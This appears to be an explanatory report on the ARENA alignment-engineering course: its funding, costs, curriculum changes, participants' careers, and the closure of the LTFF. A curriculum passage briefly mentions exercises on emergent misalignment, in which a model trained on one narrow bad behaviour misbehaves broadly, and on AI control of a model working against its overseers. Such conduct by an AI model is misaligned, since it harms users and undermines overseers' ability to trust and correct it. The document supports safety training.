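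The organisers agreed that the course spent too much time on mechanistic interpretability. They defended it as a good subject for beginners, who can get quick feedback without much computing power or prior knowledge, but suspected that it was popular with new researchers partly because courses like theirs had produced so much teaching material for it. They planned to add other ways of working with a model's internal signals. They also planned to encourage capstones on adversarial training, which exposes a model to inputs designed to make it fail, and scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise systems that people can't easily check. They left full chapters on such subjects for later, because they wanted help from experts and worried that good teaching material could also speed up the development of more powerful AI.

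A reader of ARENA's report wrote that the course seemed to have trained "a cohort of potential capabilities researchers". McDougall apologised for not discussing the risk more fully. He said that ARENA had advertised to people who already knew about alignment and screened for them, that participants had mixed with alignment researchers throughout, and that all of them had chosen alignment-related capstones, though this wasn't strictly required. In the survey, participants' median estimate of the chance that they would pursue a career in technical AI safety was over 70%, so a fair number might still do something else.

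Another commenter replied that good intentions might not be enough, because alignment jobs were less secure and paid less, so people might take capabilities jobs they would rather avoid. The commenter added that what participants did in their first year would be weak evidence of what they would be doing after two or three. McDougall answered that the contacts and community he had valued at MLAB also made people more likely to work in alignment. He said he would change his mind if a significant fraction of participants were working on capabilities a year later, but he did not expect that.

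An ARENA 2.0 participant later wrote that there was a good chance they would work on capabilities the following year. They preferred alignment and were applying to several labs, but had been without full funding for several months. The LTFF was short of money at the time, although the participant did not say whether they had applied to it. They did not blame the course. They thought that training competent technical researchers also gives them the skills to work on capabilities, and that McDougall had taken reasonable steps to steer people towards alignment.

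## Later funders, later cohorts and where participants went, 2023 to 2026

Open Philanthropy continued to fund ARENA after the second cohort. In November 2023, two months before the third cohort, Open Philanthropy recommended £100,000, and two larger grants followed:

| Date | Pounds | Dollars at the time |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | £100,000 | $127,350 |
| July 2024 | £245,895 | $318,272 |
| January 2025 | £845,790 | $1,037,061 |

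Open Philanthropy first announced the 2025 grant as £817,200. It had added £28,590 by May, according to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025). Including three earlier grants, Open Philanthropy's known support for ARENA totals about $1.87 million. The 2025 grant was about 24 times the LTFF's average grant.

In its reports on the fourth to eighth cohorts, ARENA thanked no other donor. ARENA wrote of a "2025 grant period" when it compared the fifth, sixth and seventh cohorts, so the January 2025 grant probably paid for all three. After the eighth cohort, in June 2026, ARENA again thanked Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The foundation had probably made a new grant by then, but the amount is unknown.

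### What a place cost

The cost per place is easiest to estimate for the fourth cohort. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £245,895 two months before the course, which 33 people took. If the whole grant paid for this cohort and nobody else contributed, each place cost about £7,450, or $9,600.

One reader of ARENA's report on that cohort commented that they could not judge the programme without knowing what it had cost. ARENA replied that its marginal cost per participant was fairly low, because it covered travel and accommodation but paid no stipends. It gave no total, and a marginal cost excludes the staff and teaching materials that ARENA would need for a cohort of any size. In the last comment in the thread, another reader asked whether the £245,895 had paid for this cohort.

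ARENA may have had money left from the previous grant, or spent part of the new one on later work, so the real figure could be higher or lower. The same division gives about £9,100 a place for the 11 people in the third cohort and £10,100 for the 84 in the fifth to seventh. ARENA spent more on housing from the fifth cohort onwards, after people in the fourth complained about poor maintenance and long journeys. All these estimates are still below the $15,000 to $25,000 a place for the second cohort, when ARENA planned to pay stipends.

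The reader who asked about cost also disputed ARENA's description of the course as a comparatively cheap way to find out whether alignment engineering suits someone, since five weeks with all expenses paid is expensive next to a hackathon. ARENA answered that hackathons are useful for a first look at the field, but its participants get weeks of training and carry out a research project. That is a good reason to fund the course as training, but a weaker reason to fund it as a way to test fit. Only two of the 33 participants became less sure that AI safety was right for them.

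### A new office and a broader course

The third cohort ran from 8 January to 2 February 2024 at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), and ARENA has stayed there since. ARENA expected to share LISA's office with the London MATS cohort, independent researchers and organisations such as Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. By the autumn, when the fourth cohort arrived, 80 to 100 people were working in the office.

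McDougall was a teaching assistant throughout the third course. A new team led by Chloe Li ran the fourth, and James Hindmarch has led the programme since the fifth. By May 2025 McDougall was working at Google DeepMind. He continued to teach on later courses and to write exercises. David Quarel, who had LTFF support for a research project in Cambridge in 2023, was head teaching assistant from the fifth cohort to the eighth.

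The new team dropped the separate chapter on training at scale and added a week on evaluations, which are tests of what a language model can do or tends to do. Participants first decide which danger worries them and what behaviour would be evidence of it. They then use a language model to write multiple-choice questions, and test another model on them with software from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Later in the week they build and test agents, which are language models that can use tools and carry out a task over many steps.

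Some people in the eighth cohort wanted more guidance on what makes an evaluation good, including its statistics. If one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 65, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Participants also thought they could have learned much of the evaluation material alone. They estimated this would have taken 1.3 weeks, compared with 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning.

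In early 2026 McDougall wrote a chapter on alignment science. One set of exercises covers emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. There are also exercises on models that reason step by step and on "investigator agents", which probe the behaviour of other models. ARENA also added material on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its overseers.

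These additions partly address a complaint the organisers accepted in 2023, that ARENA concentrated too much on mechanistic interpretability. The subject is still popular. It was the favourite part of the course for 15 of the 29 people in the seventh cohort and 9 of 26 in the eighth, although one participant in the eighth asked whether ARENA should cut back on it now that employers' priorities had changed.

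The eighth cohort ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026. ARENA received 571 applications, by far the most it had received, and 27 people started the course. The ninth cohort was due to finish in early November. By the end of that month, ARENA had published a call for applicants to the tenth.

Many more people use the exercises without coming to London. In *My Experience Self-Studying The ARENA Program*, Shimin Zhang (2026) rated it 9 out of 10 for usefulness and enjoyment but found studying alone could be isolating. TARA, a part-time programme in the Asia-Pacific region, teaches the curriculum on 14 Saturdays to people with jobs or other studies. AI Safety Montréal's *AI Safety Technical Fundamentals* describes a similar free course that began in November 2026, with up to 12 places a session. After its fifth cohort, ARENA concluded that helping such groups and independent learners would now do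 more good than further small improvements to the London course.

### Early participants' careers

Joseph Bloom's career is the best documented among participants in the first two cohorts. By May 2025 he was working at the UK AI Security Institute, a little over two years after the LTFF funded his independent research. He returned to ARENA that spring and again in the autumn to give careers talks.

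Information about the other participants comes mainly from lists of employers. In July 2024 ARENA wrote that people from its first three cohorts had become safety engineers at organisations including Apollo Research, Anthropic and METR, which measures what AI agents can do. Others had joined MATS or LASR, another research programme in London. Two years later ARENA added the UK AI Security Institute to the employers and said that some alumni had founded organisations. Neither list includes participants' names or numbers, so it is impossible to tell how typical these careers are.

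The organisers planned to contact participants about six months after the second cohort, but ARENA does not seem to have published any results. Without published results, people outside ARENA cannot tell how many participants were working on AI capabilities a year later, which was the test McDougall had set for the course.

### Offers, plans and jobs

ARENA has published more detailed figures since its fourth cohort. It surveys participants before or on the first day of the course, and again on the last day, when it asks about full-time AI safety positions that will start within four months.

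| Cohort | Dates | Applications | Participants | Confirmed posts | Applying or planning to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | September to October 2024 | about 350 | 33 | 4 | 24 |
| 5.0 | April to May 2025 | about 350 | 28 | 8, most of them confirmed before the course | 19 |
| 6.0 | September to October 2025 | about 280 | 27 | 4 | 23 |
| 7.0 | January to February 2026 | about 370 | 29 | none reported; 4 people in hiring processes | 24 |
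| 8.0 | May to June 2026 | 571 | 26 | 6, all confirmed before the course; 6 more people in hiring processes | 13 |

On the last day of the course, 22 of the 143 participants across the five cohorts had a confirmed position. Everyone with a position in the eighth cohort, and most of those with one in the fifth, had it before they arrived. At most 11 people, or 8%, could have secured a full-time position during the course. Some of the positions were doctoral places, and some participants were continuing work they already did.

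The last column records only what participants planned to do. Those who planned to apply for jobs had just spent weeks among AI safety researchers, and some would later change their minds or receive only rejections. ARENA acknowledged after the seventh cohort that the job market was still highly competitive.

These figures could also make ARENA look less useful than it is. Five weeks is a very short time to find a job, and a survey on the last day misses everything that happens later. Asking the same people again after a year would help, but none of the five reports includes job figures for an earlier cohort. ARENA expected a fuller picture of the eighth cohort to emerge over the following months.

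The surveys are better evidence of what participants thought they had learned. In the eighth cohort, average confidence rose from 3.7 to 6.4 out of 10 in mechanistic interpretability, from 3.0 to 6.0 in reinforcement learning, and from 3.7 to 7.3 in evaluations. The three previous cohorts reported similar gains. ARENA did not test these skills directly. People learning a subject also often discover how little they knew at the start, a problem ARENA raised after the sixth cohort. It later asked participants to judge their first answers in hindsight, and in the seventh cohort roughly equal numbers thought they had overestimated, underestimated and correctly judged their skills.

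### How much of a career is ARENA's doing?

It is hard to tell how much ARENA affected participants' careers, because some of them would have become AI safety researchers even if the course had taught them nothing. ARENA chooses people partly for how likely they are to pursue AI safety, and then gives them a coding test and an interview. Fewer than one in 20 applicants started the eighth course. Of the 26 who finished, 12 had or were working towards a doctorate, and eight had previous experience in AI safety.

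Liza Tennant's career shows why it is hard to tell how much ARENA contributed to participants' later jobs. Tennant came to the fifth cohort from University College London and knew enough about reinforcement learning to give the other participants a guest talk on it. Four months later, Tennant was a researcher at Google DeepMind. ARENA may have helped, but Tennant was clearly a strong candidate already.

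There is some direct evidence that the course led to opportunities. Two people in the eighth cohort were in hiring processes that came about because they were at ARENA and LISA, as were at least two in the sixth and one in the seventh. Another member of the sixth found a part-time role through the course. ARENA called the two eighth-cohort cases "counterfactual placements", meaning jobs that people would not otherwise have found, but neither person had the job yet.

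ARENA also claims to save people time. Participants in the fourth to eighth cohorts estimated that they would have needed 9 to 11 weeks on average to learn the material alone, compared with four weeks of teaching in London. If so, the course saved them five to seven weeks, which is useful but small compared with a career. One member of the eighth cohort thought the main benefit was the structure and motivation to study the material at all. For people who would otherwise never have learned it, the course would be more valuable than the time saved suggests.

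ARENA's career figures may also overlap with those of other programmes. MATS has trained 446 people over four years and reports that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. It lists Apollo Research among the organisations its alumni co-founded, and ARENA lists Apollo among its alumni's employers, so someone who took ARENA, then joined MATS and then got a job at Apollo could appear in both programmes' figures.

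An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 30 of every 100 ARENA participants would have entered MATS anyway, that ARENA raises this to 40, and that MATS raises a person's chance of a career in AI safety from 50% to 80%. With ARENA, 32 of the 40 people who enter MATS have such careers, and both programmes can count all 32. Without ARENA, only 30 of those 40 would have entered MATS. Of these, 24 would have had careers in AI safety, as would five of the other ten, for a total of 29. ARENA has therefore added three careers through this route.

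At £7,450 a place, 100 places cost £745,000, or about £248,000 for each of three added careers. If ARENA instead raised the number entering MATS from 30 to 60, it would add nine careers at about £83,000 each. The course's value depends heavily on how much it improves people's chances, which nobody has measured.

ARENA could use its own records to roughly measure its effect on participants' careers. Twenty-six people did not take up the places it offered them in the fifth to eighth cohorts, mostly because of visas, availability or personal circumstances. They had passed the same selection process as the participants, so their careers would be a much fairer comparison than those of rejected applicants. This would be more informative than another survey on the last day, though several of the 26 postponed and came later, one had taken another job, and such a small group could reveal only a large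 effect.

It is similarly hard to tell how much ARENA contributed to Bloom's career. ARENA was only one of several sources of help, and his own ability and persistence must have mattered a great deal. He might have reached the AI Security Institute without it.

### The end of the LTFF

The LTFF closed in August 2026. EA Funds announced the decision on the same day that it launched a replacement, the Transformative AI Fund. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* dates that launch to August 2026. According to EA Funds, the LTFF had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. About a third of that money went out in the 16 months from January 2022.

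The managers had decided to leave, and EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* sets out one manager's reasons. Few other funders made AI safety grants when the fund began, but by 2026 several had large programmes, including some for people changing careers. The managers also had other work they considered more valuable. Habryka, for example, had started Lightcone Commons, a platform through which several donors fund projects together.

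Another reason was friction with the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. Some of the grants that most excited the manager, such as those to individuals, companies or projects close to politics, also created legal or reputational risks for the centre. The manager had begun to avoid certain grants because of this. The manager thought the centre's caution was reasonable but did not want to keep working within it.

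The LTFF's outgoing team decided that EA Funds should not give the fund's name to new managers, because they thought its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people and their successors should earn their own reputation. They planned to distribute about $2.8 million of the remaining money themselves, mainly through Lightcone Commons, and to give about $0.9 million to the new fund. One reader approved of the plan but warned that, in such a small field, much of the money would probably go to the managers' friends and former colleagues.

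The Transformative AI Fund has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and expects most of its grants to be below $150,000. It accepts applications from individuals, as the LTFF did. But whereas the LTFF paid dozens of people to gain skills in 2022, EA Funds now argues that the field has plenty of courses, fellowships and upskilling grants but too few new organisations that can hire people. Jobs already seemed hard to get in 2023, when Thomas Larsen expected every employer to reject Bloom.

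The new fund also plans to publish more about its grants. It will leave private grants out of the public database but include them in the totals of its quarterly reports. It promised to publish the first report before the end of 2026.
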